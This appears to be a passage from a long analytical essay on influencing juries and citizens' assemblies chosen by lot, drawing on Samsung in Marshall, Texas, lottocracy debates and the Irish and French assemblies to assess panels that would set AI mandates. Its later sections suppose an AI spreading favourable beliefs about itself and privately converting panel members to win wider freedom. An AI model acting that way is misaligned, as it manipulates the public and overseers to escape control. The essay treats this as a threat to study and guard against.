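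Its best-known gift was an outdoor ice rink. Cohen and Gurun write that the rink stood directly outside the federal courthouse, in view of every juror who went in, but IP CloseUp places it in front of the town's historic courthouse. *Yes, You Can Ice Skate In East Texas!*, an item from the local radio station KNUE, describes it as part of a Christmas lights festival and due to close when the festival ended. Jurors at a summer trial would therefore not have seen it in use.

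We can only infer that Samsung wanted to influence juries from when and where it spent money. The spending began after the lawsuits did and went to a small community with little other business. If Samsung's aim was influence, the spending did not work reliably. In February 2015, a Marshall jury awarded $15.7 million against the company (Bounds, 2015, *East Texas Jury Awards $15.7M Against Samsung in Patent Dispute*).

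Lawyers also studied the jury pool, paying $30,000 to $100,000 a day for mock juries of East Texans, by Raymond's account. After losing to TiVo, EchoStar's lawyers helped stage two mock trials before their next case in the district. They had planned to argue both that EchoStar had not infringed the patent and that the patent was invalid. The mock jurors took this as a sign that they were lying, so the lawyers dropped the non-infringement argument. They also gave a local attorney a leading part, and in May 2007 they won. This lawfully combined the two kinds of influence. The lawyers could not approach the jurors before the trial, but they could learn what persuaded similar people and use it in court.

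Defendants won seven of the nine patent cases that went to a verdict in the district in 2007. If plaintiffs had still had a 90 percent chance of winning each trial, defendants would have won that many less than once in 100,000 times. The people of East Texas cannot have changed that much in a year or so. Raymond credits better presentations, Supreme Court rulings that favoured defendants, and weaker cases that plaintiffs brought because the district had become so attractive. Whichever of these mattered most, the episode counts against a simple version of the objection, in which the jury pool's leaning settles the verdict, because what the jury hears can change so much.

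### Advertising and verdicts

Cohen and Gurun looked for the same behaviour across the United States. They matched about 13,300 federal lawsuits involving listed companies, from 1995 to 2014, with records of how much each company spent on advertising in each metropolitan area. After a company was sued in an area, it spent about 23 percent more on advertising there. Its spending did not rise before the suit, or in similar markets at the same time, and it returned to normal about three years later, when most suits were over.

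Plaintiffs also advertised more after a lawsuit, which is hard to explain as an effort to reassure customers, since no one had accused them of anything. Television spending rose most where people aged 50 to 54, about the age of the average juror, watched a lot of television, and did not rise where the heavy viewers were small children.

Another of the paper's tests, which compares patent suits with tort suits, is less convincing. Spending rose by about 29 percent after patent suits, which juries nearly always decide, and by a statistically insignificant 8 percent after tort suits (claims for injury or other harm). Cohen and Gurun treat torts as decided mainly by judges, but juries decide many of them too. The difference between the two estimates also falls just short of conventional statistical significance if they are treated as independent.

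The evidence on verdicts is weaker still. Among about 600 cases that ended in a judgment, defendants won more often when they advertised more and less often when plaintiffs did. Defendants typically won 51 percent of the time, and spending the median amount, $183,000, was associated with a chance of winning about 21 percentage points higher. These are correlations, and Cohen and Gurun call the evidence suggestive. A company that spends heavily on advertising may also hire better lawyers, and the comparison excludes the more than 90 percent of lawsuits that settle.

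Even so, their figures help with the question of cost. A company that cannot know who the jurors will be has to advertise to a whole metropolitan area to reach a handful of them, which raises the cost per juror. But $183,000 is only about 3 percent of the $6 million that they give as the median damages award in intellectual property cases, so the advertising is still not expensive for a large company. It also sells products and, unlike bribery, carries no risk of prison.

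Some kinds of spending were easier to detect than others. A rink with Samsung's name on it was easy for people in Marshall to see, but it is hard for a viewer to notice that a company is spending a fifth more on local advertising. Finding that pattern required a commercial database covering two decades and dozens of markets.

Anyone could see who had paid for the rink, the steer and the advertisements, because sponsors want their names known. But no one has shown that any of this spending changed a particular verdict.

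### What TC Heartland changed

Until May 2017, a patent holder could sue an American company almost anywhere the company sold its products. The Supreme Court then held in *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods* that the patent holder must sue either in the state where the company is incorporated or in a district where it has infringed the patent and has a regular place of business.

Cohen and Gurun report that Samsung drastically cut back its charitable activities in Marshall at around the same time, which they take as a sign of what the gifts had been for. Their claim that companies could no longer shop for a favourable court in patent cases goes too far, because the ruling did not change the separate rule that plaintiffs can generally sue foreign companies in any district. Samsung also had offices and facilities in the area, which Legal Newsline's *TiVo sues Samsung* gave as the reason for the choice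 of court when TiVo itself sued Samsung in Marshall.

Juries in the district have kept deciding cases against Samsung, often awarding far more than in the years of the rink. *Power of Truelove*, by McKool Smith, a law firm that represents patent holders, lists verdicts of $303 million in 2023 and of $142 million and $192 million in 2024. Casady's *EDTX Jury Hits Samsung with $78.5M Verdict in Infringement Case* (2025) reports that a jury awarded $78.5 million in September 2025, about a week after a judge threw out another award of $111.7 million. A verdict of $445.5 million followed within weeks, and Casady's *Judge Gilstrap Mulls Permanent Injunction Against Samsung* (2026) describes the patent holder's attempt to have the products barred as well. Samsung has also won in the district, and Managing IP's *Behind the case* credits one victory to analogies with walkie-talkies and real estate.

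The verdicts don't establish that Samsung did worse because it stopped giving. The patents, the products and the sums in dispute were all different, and nobody knows how the same juries would have decided if the skating had continued. The cutback is also weaker evidence of motive than it seems, because Samsung still had a reason to please Marshall juries if it expected to face them again. It may have stopped because it doubted that the gifts worked, or for some unrelated reason.

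### Publicity before a trial, and the remedies

Experiments on pretrial publicity give firmer evidence of effects on verdicts. Typically, some participants read news coverage of a case, others read something neutral, and all then act as jurors in a mock trial. In 1999 Steblay and colleagues pooled 44 such tests with 5,755 participants. According to a summary of this research in The Jury Expert (2014), people who had seen negative coverage of a defendant were more likely to vote guilty than those who had seen less or none. The average correlation was 0.16. If half of all participants voted guilty, that would correspond to guilty votes from about 58 percent of those exposed and 42 percent of the rest.

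*The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a dissertation that combined 98 effects, found that coverage in a defendant's favour lowered perceptions of guilt. Such coverage is the closest laboratory parallel to a sponsored ice rink. The size of the effect varied with the type of crime, whether the case was real, and whether researchers counted the votes of individuals or of whole juries. The figures do not carry over directly to Marshall, because news that a murder suspect has confessed bears on the verdict in a way that a skating session does not.

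The most obvious way for courts to counter publicity is to ask candidates about it. Questioning works best when the influence is specific and uncommon. A lawyer can ask who has a child on a Samsung scholarship and reject the one person who says yes. If half the candidates have taken their children skating, three rejections will remove few of them, and the judge is unlikely to dismiss them all as biased. Questioning also relies on people knowing what has influenced them. According to *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions* (2024), many jurors believe they can ignore what they have read, and many judges believe they can correct for it, but both are typically wrong.

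Instructions from the judge are not much better at countering pretrial publicity. In *Your Bias is Rubbing Off on Me*, Ruva and Coy ran an experiment with 495 mock jurors in 96 juries. Before deliberating, participants who had seen coverage hostile to the defendant were the most likely to vote guilty, and those who had seen coverage hostile to the prosecution were the least likely. Temple Law's 2019 commentary of the same name, written for trial lawyers, concludes from the study that asking jurors to put publicity out of their minds or telling them to decide only on the facts has limited effect. Teaching jurors about bias may not help either. In *Trial by Tabloid* (2022), some participants watched an educational video about bias before a murder trial, and it did not reduce the effect of what they had read.

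Those participants had read the coverage nine days earlier on average, so a short delay does not remove its effect. Steblay and colleagues found larger effects in studies that left more time between the coverage and the judgement. One possible reason is that people remember a claim longer than they remember where they heard it. If so, a draw held long after a campaign would not necessarily be safer than one held the week after.

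Moving the trial replaces an exposed jury pool with one that has not seen the coverage, so nobody has to forget anything. Palo Alto University's *Extra! Extra! Read all about it* summarises a 2018 study by Bakhshay and Haney, who found that coverage of death penalty cases tended to be highly negative and sensational, but that courts rarely moved the trials. Moving a trial also works only if the influence is local. A Texas court could send a case to a town without a Samsung rink, but the organisers of a national panel on AI could not find a region where nobody uses chatbots.

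## The dispute over government by lot

Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher at Rutgers University, wants people picked by lot, as jurors are, to make a country's laws, with no elections at all. He proposed this in a 2014 article, *Against Elections*, and developed it at length in a 2024 book, *Lottocracy*. Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick, who study politics at New York University, answered the article with an early version of the objection to late random selection. They argued that if the lottery could pick anyone, people who want to sway its decisions have reason to influence everyone.

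### Twenty legislatures and no elections

*The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures* (Guerrero 2021) argues that elections restrain politicians only if voters know what their representative has done, understand the issue, and can tell whether the result was good for them or for the country. Most voters know little of this and have little reason to learn it, because one vote almost never decides an election. That leaves politicians free to serve whoever can reward them. Guerrero calls officials "captured" if they advance the interests of the powerful where those conflict with good or responsive policy.

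His remedy is a set of legislatures that each handle a single issue. In the version quoted in The Dish's *Legislation By Lotto* (2014), each has 300 members who serve for three years. The book proposes 20 legislatures of 450 members each, with a third of the members changing every year. Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, a critical review of the book, describes how they would work. Advocacy groups and citizens' groups would propose policies, and members in their second or third year would choose which to take up. In a "learning phase", the members would then hear from experts, advocates and people the policy would affect, before deliberating and voting. They would earn at least $100,000 a year.

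Guerrero expects such bodies to resist capture partly because nobody can influence who gets in and members have no campaigns to fund, which are also reasons Bagg gives for juries. In an essay reproduced at length in *Alexander Guerrero*, a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, he adds that without fundraising it should be easier to check whether anyone was buying members off. He also thinks attempts at capture would be more visible in a legislature with only one subject.

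As with Frazier's council, the draw is random but not late. All 450 members would be identifiable for three years. A reader commenting on Equality by Lot's *Alex Guerrero* (2014) objected that lobbyists would need to win over only one or two persuasive or high-status members.

### Why public opinion would still be worth buying

Landa and Pevnick, in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, published in 2021, accept for the sake of argument that the lottery itself is perfectly fair. They then reason as follows:

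1. Ordinary citizens have little reason to study policy, since any one of them is unlikely to affect it. Their views therefore often come from groups with money and a large stake in the issue.
2. A lottery takes some of these citizens and gives them power and wide discretion.
3. Policy then depends on what the public at large believes, as it does under elections.
4. So anyone with a stake in policy gains by changing those beliefs, and rich, well-organised groups are best placed to do it.

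Their example is energy companies, which would have every reason to try to influence how the public sees climate change.

Landa and Pevnick see no convincing way to show whether a lottery or elections would limit persuasion more, so they do not claim that persuasion would work better under a lottery. Whether a lottery makes influence more expensive therefore depends on what the persuader did before. A company that used to court a few legislators would have to spend far more to sway a whole population, but one that already paid for political advertising could continue much as before.

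Guerrero anticipated the point in his 2014 article, in a passage that Landa and Pevnick quote. He wrote that the typical person picked by lot will not have followed most issues closely, and that an advertisement is unlikely to give much guidance in writing and supporting a particular law. Elections are easier to influence because the advertiser only has to change how people see a candidate's character.

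Landa and Pevnick reply that interest groups could promote a broad ideology with implications for many issues, and recruit people to identify with it, without teaching the public the details. Someone who identifies as an opponent of red tape, for example, would not need to remember an advertisement about emission limits to oppose them. The groups could then lobby any adherents the lottery picked, and celebrate and reward those who championed the cause.

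Guerrero's own standard for democracy makes this harder to resist. Replying to readers of Equality by Lot's *Alexander Guerrero's new book* (2024), he wrote that a democratic system should be responsive, meaning that policy should track what people believe, prefer or value, and would have been different if they had believed something else. A legislature that met this standard would also respond to beliefs that an energy company had paid to spread. Guerrero relies on the learning phase to correct such beliefs, but the more thoroughly it does so, the less the outcome depends on what the public thought. A reviewer in Boston Review makes the related complaint that his system promises better solutions only to the extent that it insulates members from everyone else's will. The reviewer also doubts that the learning phase would work, since the powerful may have captured the experts too.

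### A vote on a mandate, or a blank page

Which side has the stronger argument depends on what the panel members have to do. If they vote yes or no on a broad mandate for an AI system, a persuader only needs to give people a general attitude. Someone who has gradually come to feel that AI is useful and its critics are alarmist will know how to vote without having learned any of the mandate's clauses, so Guerrero's remark about detailed guidance has little force here. The vote is much like an election in which the mandate is the candidate, and making it likeable may be enough to get it approved.

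Drafting is different, because the panel has to write the mandate itself, including which actions need human approval, how much money the system may spend unsupervised and who inspects its records. A company might care most about one exemption that hardly anyone in the pool has heard of. Warm feelings about AI would tilt the members in its favour but would not lead them to write that exemption, so Guerrero is nearer the truth about advertising here. However, people who have never drafted a rule will ask for help, and whoever helps them can suggest the exemption. A chatbot could do this too, unlike the advertisements Guerrero's argument was about, which can't answer questions.

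The political theorist Alex Zakaras proposed a chamber of randomly chosen citizens that could accept or reject bills from an elected legislature, but not amend them. Landa and Pevnick object that, because the citizens could only vote yes or no, the legislature could be sure of passing any bill they thought slightly better than the existing law.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose mandates are rated from 0, which gives an AI no freedom, to 10, which gives it complete freedom, and each member prefers whichever option is closer to their own ideal. The current rules are at 1, and the median member's ideal is 4. A drafter who wants as much freedom as possible for the AI can win approval for a mandate just below 7, because 7 and 1 are equally far from 4. If persuasion moves the median member's ideal to 4.5, the drafter can go almost to 8. The drafter's limit is 2m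 − q, where m is the median member's ideal and q is the current position, so the limit rises by two points for each point that m rises.

Persuading the whole pool is therefore worth more to someone who also writes the question. Rival drafts weaken this advantage. Frazier's council, for example, would choose among competing constitutions, so a company that asked for 7 could lose to a research group that offered 5.

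### A reward for whoever gets picked

Landa and Pevnick describe a second route that requires no persuasion. If a trade group is known for giving lucrative jobs to former legislators who served its interests, the people the lottery picks next already know what a helpful vote could be worth, so the group doesn't have to approach them. Landa and Pevnick fear that this would be worse under a lottery than under elections. Politicians who want another term cannot stray too far from their voters. Members picked by lot will leave office however they behave, so pleasing a rich group may be the best way to profit from being chosen.

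Late random selection does not block this, since the expectation exists before the draw and nobody has to send a message afterwards. A large pool doesn't help either. In the worked example, with ten million people and 101 seats, a persuader had to convert about 495,000 people to gain five seats, because almost all the converts would never serve. A reward that depends on selection goes only to people who do serve. If N is the number of people in the pool, n the number of seats, c the cost of one convert and R the reward, then:

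Cost of gaining k seats by persuasion = k · c · N/n

Largest possible cost of rewards = n · R

Expanding the pool from ten million people to 100 million would raise the number a persuader has to convert to 4.95 million, but it would not change the cost of rewarding the members who are drawn. Suppose a company's reputation leads every member to expect a job worth an extra $200,000 in return for supporting the broad mandate. With either pool, rewarding all 101 members would cost $20.2 million, and rewarding a bare majority of 51 would cost $10.2 million.

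Rewards are also wasteful because about 45 of the 101 members would have supported the mandate anyway. The company can't easily refuse them what it gives the others, so it pays 51 people to gain six votes. And it isn't certain that $200,000 would change six people's minds.

A secret ballot makes the reward much less effective. If the company cannot see how anyone voted, it can reward only the verdict, for instance by hiring former members generously whenever the panel approves a broad mandate. A member who switches sides then changes her chance of the job only if the other 100 members split evenly. If each of them has a 45 percent chance of voting in favour, that happens about 5 percent of the time, so the $200,000 job gives her an incentive worth about $9,600. Guerrero, replying to readers of Equality by Lot, suggested anonymous votes as one protection against pressure and threats. But the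 other members would still hear who argued for the mandate, and the company could reward them for it.

The company also needs a record of giving jobs to past panel members. Members of the first panel on an AI mandate would have no predecessors whose careers they could look at. After several panels there might be a pattern, but if everyone who could be picked has heard of it, journalists probably have too. This kind of influence is therefore easier to notice than a slow change in opinion, and the contract names the employer. It is still hard to show that the job was payment for a vote, an exchange that Landa and Pevnick call implicit and rarely provable.

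A job taken after serving looks more suspicious if the service was short. An energy company has an innocent reason to hire someone who spent three years working on energy in a legislature, because she has relevant expertise. It would be harder to explain why a bus driver who served for a week became a well-paid adviser to an AI company.

Many historical lotteries punished members who abused their office. Landa and Pevnick expect that such penalties would lead some people to decline to serve, and that those who accepted might be less cautious or fonder of fame, a bias that demographic quotas would not correct. Compulsory service would prevent this, but they think it would restrict freedom too much. Guerrero's book proposes safeguards against later rewards, and Boston Review asks why an elected legislature could not adopt the same ones. That is a fair objection to replacing elections, but it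 matters less for a single panel on AI, where a public register of 101 people's later employers would be cheap to keep.

### Bagg's narrower job for a lottery

Bagg shares many of these worries but defends lotteries as a way to stop factions from taking over public institutions. Bagg points out that Athens and the late medieval Italian republics used lotteries mainly for this purpose, and that a small group can serve it without representing the population accurately. Most advocates instead want a lottery to produce a group that resembles the public.

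Bagg thinks lawmaking is the wrong job for such a group because the job has no fixed limits. Each law competes with others for money and affects how they work, so members would need years of training to form independent opinions. By then they would have careers and contacts that others could exploit. With shorter terms, members would depend on facilitators to frame the issues, and Bagg expects these facilitators to become extremely powerful and attract extraordinary efforts at capture. He doesn't think single-issue legislatures avoid the problem, because someone would still have to settle priorities between them, probably behind the scenes.

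Guerrero concedes part of this. In UVA Law's *Free Range Podcast Alex Guerrero* (2023), he called it an open question whether anyone could design a system without elections that would keep special interests from capturing highly technical policy. He argued in defence that elected officials face the same experts and bureaucrats, and that special interests often capture the officials too.

Bagg would instead use citizen oversight juries to judge between rival claimants in particular cases by well-defined standards. Jurors would need little training, so their trainers would have few chances to manipulate them.

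A jury deciding whether a company had broken an existing AI mandate would fit this model well, because it would hear two sides, weigh evidence and apply a rule. Persuading the whole pool would also be harder, because nobody can campaign about a case that has not yet arisen. A company could still spend years making itself liked, as Samsung may have tried to do in Marshall.

Setting the original mandate fits less well, even if the panel only votes yes or no. The acceptable level of risk depends on what people would get in return and what the alternatives are, and the members have no agreed standard for weighing these. Whoever writes the briefing chooses which comparisons the members see.

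### Keeping out all reasons

The political theorist Peter Stone has argued that a lottery shuts out bad reasons by shutting out all reasons. Bribery and friendship can't win anyone a seat, and neither can wisdom or honesty. A lottery is worth using when bad reasons would otherwise be likely to influence a choice and good ones would not improve it much.

Stone's point also implies that the lottery protects only the selection of members. It picks them without reasons, but they vote for reasons, some of which may come from a campaign. To protect the verdict in the same way, organisers would have to draw it by lot too, for instance by tossing a coin between a broad mandate and a narrow one. Neither persuasion nor evidence that the AI was dangerous could then change the odds.

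### Who would raise the alarm?

Nobody has yet observed the campaigns that Landa and Pevnick predict, because no country has a government of the kind Guerrero proposes. Landa and Pevnick acknowledge that no such campaigns have formed around deliberative polls, in which a random sample discusses an issue and then answers a survey, or around the citizens' assembly in British Columbia. They attribute this to the polls' lack of authority and to the assembly's subject, which created no obvious winners or losers in advance. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the absence of campaigns around such panels can't count against their theory. A binding AI mandate would be a much better test, because it would have both authority and obvious winners.

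The debate since the book appeared has been mostly about whether elections should be abolished. In her review of the book, *Lottocracy*, Greene (2026) notes that Landa and Pevnick returned to the subject in 2025 to criticise Guerrero's claim that the failures of elections are endemic. Her own complaint is that Guerrero's system has no place for organised opposition, which can push back against prevailing views. This bears on detection, because in an election a party that loses votes to a misleading campaign has a strong reason to investigate and expose it. Under a lottery no candidate loses a seat, so other people would have to watch for such campaigns. With an AI mandate, rival companies and campaign groups might have enough at stake to do so.

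They would find some kinds of influence much more easily than others. An energy company's advertisements usually carry its name, but a broad ideology also reaches people through friends, teachers and the news. A member who has held it for ten years may sincerely think of it as her own.

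## Citizens' assemblies in Ireland and France: what happens around the draw

No country lets citizens drawn by lot make its laws, but many governments have asked such citizens for advice. A citizens' assembly hears evidence over several weekends, discusses it in small groups and votes on recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 considered abortion, among other subjects. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate of 2019 to 2020 considered how to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Outsiders had good reason to want to influence the members on both subjects, although politicians decided what to do with the recommendations.

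### Who ends up among the volunteers

Many assemblies recruit in two stages, inviting a random sample and then drawing the panel from those who volunteer. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) notes that the volunteers are typically a very skewed group. According to *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025), the skew is usually ideological as well as demographic. Quotas correct it only for the traits that organisers choose to measure.

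This gives a persuader a way to tilt the panel without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose organisers invite 20,000 people, 45 percent of whom support a broad mandate for an AI system, and one in ten accepts. The 2,000 volunteers then include 900 supporters. If a campaign got 200 more of the invited supporters to accept, the volunteers would split evenly, 1,100 to 1,100. Under the worked example's assumptions, the AI's chance of winning over a panel of 101 would rise from 16 to 50 percent, an increase that would otherwise take half a million conversions. The campaign would still have to reach supporters all over the country, since only the organisers know who will get a letter. But it would be asking people who already agree to give up a few weekends, which is probably easier than changing the minds of people who don't. A quota on opinions about AI would block this if people answered honestly.

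They may have reasons not to. Baharav and Flanigan note that under Leximin, a selection rule that raises the lowest chances of selection as far as possible, a volunteer can guarantee herself a seat by lying about traits the quotas cover, such as age. If she claims a combination that the quotas need and few volunteers have, the algorithm can raise her chance to 1. Baharav and Flanigan propose a rule called Goldilocks, whose basic form minimises the sum of two ratios, the highest chance divided by the average and the average divided by the lowest. A chance close to certainty would make the first ratio large, so the rule avoids such chances where the quotas allow.

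### The most random draw that quotas allow

De Azevedo and Gölz pursue a different aim in the second stage. They maximise entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the draw is:

H = −Σ λ(P) · log λ(P), summed over every panel P that meets the quotas

Here λ(P) is the probability of drawing panel P. If the quotas are the only constraint, H is highest when every valid panel is equally likely. To draw a panel with equal probability, their program first counts the valid panels. It goes through the volunteers in turn, adding the number of panels that include each person to the number that don't. When there are too many quotas to count this way, it enforces some of them by drawing panels and rejecting any that don't meet them. The program could handle 78 of 86 real lotteries.

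Higher entropy in the draw can make bribery harder. Baharav and Flanigan describe how organisers publish an anonymised list of panels, usually 1,000, and draw one in public. Suppose someone learned the names behind that list and bribed six people who appear together on one panel. The probability that all six would serve is at least one in 1,000. If there were 2,000 volunteers and every set of 101 were equally likely to be drawn, the probability would be about one in 70 million.

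However, the briber's average return is the same in both cases. If every volunteer has the same chance of a seat, about one in 20, 120 bribes buy six seats on average under any algorithm. Extra randomness only prevents a briber from choosing people who are likely to be drawn together. It doesn't protect against persuasion that reached all the volunteers before the draw. Some seats also remain predictable. If the quotas require five people from a remote region and only five volunteer, all five are certain to serve.

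### Ireland: six months in public view

Interviewers recruited the 99 members and 99 substitutes of Ireland's 2016 assembly door to door, without a draw among volunteers. According to a 2018 statement by the Citizens' Assembly, the interviewers worked for RED C, a polling company, and visited randomly chosen districts to fill quotas for age, gender and social class. For a later assembly, organisers picked households at random from a national address database and invited people there to apply, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* page.

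The assembly first met on 15 October 2016. The Irish Times' *Debates 'inappropriate' for Citizens' Assembly members* reported straight afterwards that the members' names were on the assembly's website. The members voted on abortion on the weekend of 22 April 2017, so anyone who wanted to approach them had 27 weeks to do it.

The assembly's chair, the judge Mary Laffoy, described those months to a committee of Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2017). The members spent five weekends and 80 hours on the subject. They heard 25 experts, six women affected by the constitutional restriction on abortion, and 17 groups from both sides. 87 percent voted against keeping the constitutional clause in full, and 64 percent wanted abortion to be lawful without restriction as to reasons. The vote to replace or amend the clause was closer, at 56 percent. Ninety-two members were present that weekend, so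 the result would have been reversed if about six had changed sides.

The assembly's rules banned private lobbying. Anyone who contacted a member to influence their views would lose the right to take part, according to the rules reprinted in the assembly's final report, *The Manner in which Referenda are held & Fixed Term Parliaments* (Citizens' Assembly, 2018). This would penalise a campaign group that hoped to address the assembly, but not someone who never planned to appear or who hid their identity. The organisers also excluded people who had advocated on any of the topics, but they relied on candidates' own answers to identify them. The Wexford Echo (2016) reported in October that the assembly was understood to have replaced a member who had once been an active pro-choice campaigner.

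Outsiders could reach the members openly by writing to the assembly. More than 13,500 submissions arrived in two months, and the staff gave members 300 of them in the Citizens' Assembly's *Random Sample of Submissions Received on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution*. Because the sample was random, someone who had sent another 13,500 letters could have expected them to fill about half of it. In 2016 that would have taken thousands of willing people, but a language model could now write the letters cheaply. The assembly published the submissions it received, so a reader might have noticed thousands of similar ones, but would not necessarily have found out who was behind them.

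Activists on both sides had been addressing the wider public for decades before the assembly, and they would probably have campaigned just as hard if parliament had handled the question alone. Their campaigns during those months are therefore little evidence of whether the draw shifted influence towards the public. The assembly also didn't keep its members' identities secret for long enough to show whether influencing a decision is harder when campaigners don't know who will make it.

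### Seats that one recruiter filled

After the climate sessions of November 2017, the Irish assembly needed 13 replacement members. In the clearest breach of the lottery, one RED C recruiter found seven of them by telephone, through friends and family, instead of knocking on doors. The breach involved neither persuasion nor bribery. All seven attended the meeting of 13 and 14 January 2018, when abortion was no longer on the agenda, and voted on how Ireland should run referendums.

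The assembly's staff discovered this through a random check of recruitment and asked RED C for an audit, which the assembly published on 21 February. The assembly removed the seven members and did not replace them. Four results could no longer stand because seven votes might have changed them, including one that had passed with 52 percent and another with 51. The Irish Times' *Seven Citizens' Assembly members not randomly recruited* reported that the recruiter was suspended pending a disciplinary process.

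There is no evidence that the recruiter cared how anyone voted, and filling places with acquaintances over Christmas has an obvious innocent explanation. But the recruiter gave acquaintances seven of the 99 seats with very little effort, and someone with a motive could have done the same. RED C made follow-up calls to confirm that people had been recruited properly, but the seven still got to vote.

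Once the staff looked, they could easily detect the breach and trace who was responsible, because they had a written procedure to compare with what had happened and the same recruiter had contacted all seven. Persuasion in ordinary conversation leaves no comparable paperwork.

### The French convention and its organisers

France recruited members of its Citizens' Convention on Climate by telephone. According to an official English summary from the convention, the polling company Harris Interactive drew more than 300,000 numbers at random on 8 August 2019, with a bailiff supervising. Calls began on 26 August, according to CESE's *Lancement du tirage au sort des 150 citoyens* (2019), a notice from the public council that organised the convention. Recruitment followed quotas for gender, age, education, occupation, region and type of area. Members received 86 euros a day plus compensation for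 lost income, while Irish members received only expenses.

CESE (2019) reports that more than 255,000 people were contacted, about 1,700 for each of the 150 seats. Equality by Lot's *More on the French Citizen Convention on the Climate* (2019), a blog post about an official video, reports that a third of responses were yes, a third were no, and a third were yes if the dates suited. If a third of the people contacted had accepted, filling 150 seats should not have taken 255,000 contacts, even with quotas, so most of the calls presumably never produced a response to the invitation. Apouey, Fourniau and Tournus (2022), in *Des citoyennes délibératives et des citoyens délibératifs*, conclude that this kind of recruitment selects motivated people who have the time.

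The French draw came late, with recruitment due to finish at the end of September 2019 and the first session opening on 4 October. From then on, at least the organisers, facilitators, experts and researchers working with the members could identify them. The assembly was due to report by the end of January 2020, but CESE's *la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat a rendu ses propositions* (2020) records that the members delivered their proposals on 21 June, 37 weeks after they first met. Ireland's assembly also overran, taking 18 months instead of the planned 12. A mandate panel that relies on a short sitting for protection therefore needs a firm end date.

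The 15-person governance committee that oversaw the convention was also an easier target for influence than the convention's 150 members. CESE published the names and positions of those on the committee ten days before the first session. The committee included the head of a climate foundation, an adviser to the chief executive of a mining company, and two people chosen by the environment minister. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022) observed the sessions and reported in *"Co-construction" in Deliberative Democracy* that the steering bodies, especially this committee, significantly affected how convention members framed the issues. They also found that convention members kept their freedom of choice and, for instance, took a carbon tax off the agenda. One of the researchers sat on the committee, so their finding about freedom of choice is not fully independent.

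Members of the convention saw the wider public as a possible obstacle to a coherent set of measures and kept their distance from it. Their proposals failed to win significant support outside the convention. Industry seems to have concentrated on a later stage. A report by the Observatoire des multinationales, a French group that monitors large companies, describes fierce lobbying by the car, aviation, agrochemical and advertising industries against the proposals before parliament could examine them.

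The group is a critic of corporate lobbying, but its account points to a gap in the displacement argument. When a panel only advises, a lobbyist can wait for its verdict and then lobby the politicians who decide what to do with it. Those politicians' names are public, and companies already employ people who know them. This may not count as displacement, since these industries would have lobbied on climate law anyway. The sectors were also identifiable, which they might not have been if they had spent the money on slowly changing public opinion. A binding mandate would remove this later stage and make the panel and the pool more attractive targets.

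### Does deliberation wash out earlier persuasion?

Suppose an AI has spent a year spreading favourable beliefs about itself. The panel members then spend several weekends hearing from experts and critics, and may drop those beliefs. If that happens reliably, influencing the whole pool is a waste of effort, and the displacement argument is much weaker.

An obvious test is to survey members before and after they deliberate, as deliberative polls do. But a large change of opinion would not show that the earlier influence had gone. In this invented example, deliberation raises support for a mandate by 15 points among people whom the AI has left alone:

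| | Before deliberation | After, if the influence survives | After, if it washes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members the AI did not influence | 45% | 60% | 60% |
| Members the AI influenced | 50% | 65% | 60% |

Researchers studying a real panel would see only the second row. They would record a rise of 15 points or 10, and either would look like people reconsidering in light of evidence, even though all of the AI's influence survives in the case with the 15-point rise.

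To tell the two apart, researchers would have to expose a random half of the participants to persuasion, let the halves deliberate separately, and measure the gap between them before and after deliberation. The share of the effect that survives is the later gap divided by the earlier one. If half of a five-point effect survived, detecting it with 80 percent power would take about 6,300 people in each half, or more than 60 panels of 101, by the formula from the worked example. A 12-point effect that survived in full would take only about 270 people in each half. Both numbers would have to be larger in practice, because members of a panel influence one another.

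Neither national assembly was an experiment of this kind. Irish members filled in surveys at the start and end of most weekends, but mainly to show the organisers how well the deliberation was working. Laffoy told parliament that the voting results had surprised parts of society and came from a thorough and rational thought process. But people may have been surprised because they had misjudged what the public already believed.

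The mock trials on pretrial publicity come closer to a proper test. In them, the coverage still affected judgements of guilt after everyone had heard the same case, which is evidence against the idea that a balanced hearing automatically removes the effect of earlier coverage. But a mock trial is much shorter than five weekends, and its jurors can't ask for more witnesses, as the Irish members could. Deliberation may well weaken planted beliefs, but these experiments give no reason to expect it to remove them all.

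It probably works best on claims that someone can state and an expert can rebut. A member who believes a certain AI system has never caused an accident will change her mind when she hears about one. A member's general liking for AI is harder to ask a witness about, and it affects which witnesses she trusts.

### How long a panel should sit

Longer deliberation gives members more chance to question the beliefs they arrived with, but it also gives outsiders more time to find the members. To compare the two effects, suppose that an AI has raised support in the pool from 45 to 50 percent, and that each weekend of balanced evidence removes an assumed 30 percent of what remains of that gain and has no other effect on opinion.

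| Weekends of deliberation | Points of influence left | AI's chance of winning with 101 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 38% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 20% |

Five weekends remove most of the advantage. But once the panel of 101 is known, converting one member has about the same effect as gaining one percentage point in the pool. Converting four members privately would therefore undo nearly everything the five weekends achieved, and the Irish timetable would have left 27 weeks to do so.

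A very short sitting can reduce the members' say. Ireland's assembly spent only one weekend on referendums, and the chair, staff and expert advisers drafted the ballot paper on the Saturday evening for a vote on the Sunday. Laffoy wrote in the Citizens' Assembly report that the time was very tight and could have had this effect, though she did not think it had. She recommended at least two weekends for each topic and suggested that members serve no more than six months. Her reasons for the limit were turnover, the strain on members' lives and the risk that they would become less typical of the public. The limit would also shorten their exposure to outsiders.

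Some Irish members happened to have a shorter exposure. The Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* page for 2016 to 2018 shows that nine joined between the January and February meetings of 2017, only about three months before the vote on abortion. They had missed the first two weekends of evidence. After February the chair stopped replacing people who left, because newcomers would have had too much to catch up on.

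Organisers can keep members' names secret so that their exposure to outside influence grows less with time. Ireland's earlier constitutional convention did this at first, because of fears that people would contact its 66 citizen members. TheJournal.ie (2012) reported that the members then agreed to publish some details. Secrecy makes it harder to approach members privately, but it also prevents neighbours and journalists from pointing out that a member is a campaigner or a recruiter's friend.

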